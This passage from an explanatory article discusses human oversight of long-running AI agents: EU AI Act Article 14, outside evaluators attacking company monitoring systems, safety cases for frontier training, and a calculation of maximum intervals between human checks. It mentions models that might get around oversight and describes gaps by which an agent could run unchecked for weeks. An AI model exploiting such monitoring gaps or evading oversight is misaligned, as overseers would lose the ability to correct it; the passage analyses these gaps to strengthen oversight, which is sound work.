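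Article 14 sets no maximum time between human checks, though a regulator could reasonably argue that a person who checks an agent once a week isn't overseeing it effectively. Other parts of the Act cover the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces risk under those rules and a California law. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal ones that might get around oversight.

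### Evaluators inside the companies

Several companies have also let outside evaluators examine their safeguards. David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring (METR, 2026). He found several new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

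The OpenAI review had stricter terms. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Companies worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals.

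In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to employees', according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Such access is valuable because outsiders can't otherwise measure what share of its agents a company monitors. But a system checked during a three-week visit may change the following month, and the evaluators had no power to stop a run.

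### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to older safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

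Several of OpenAI's proposals would help with long runs, such as keeping records of agents' activity that nobody can alter and live monitoring that can alert a person and pause a run. But the guidelines cover only training, not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run.

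OpenAI plans to require a safety case about monitoring for each category of work its agents launch, and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools and requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

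None of these rules, as published so far, limits how long an agent may work without a person checking on it. OpenAI's planned 30-minute interval comes closest, but it limits the time between automated checks. The countdown to the automatic pause starts only after an alert. If the monitor raises no alert, an agent could work for a month without a person checking on it and still comply with both rules.

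A safety case for a long run could include and justify a limit on the time between human checks. If a company can review and repair at most 1,000 actions before the damage becomes unacceptable, an agent taking two actions a minute shouldn't run much longer than eight hours without a check. Four sub-agents each working at that pace would reduce the interval to about two hours. Irreversible actions would still need approval in advance.
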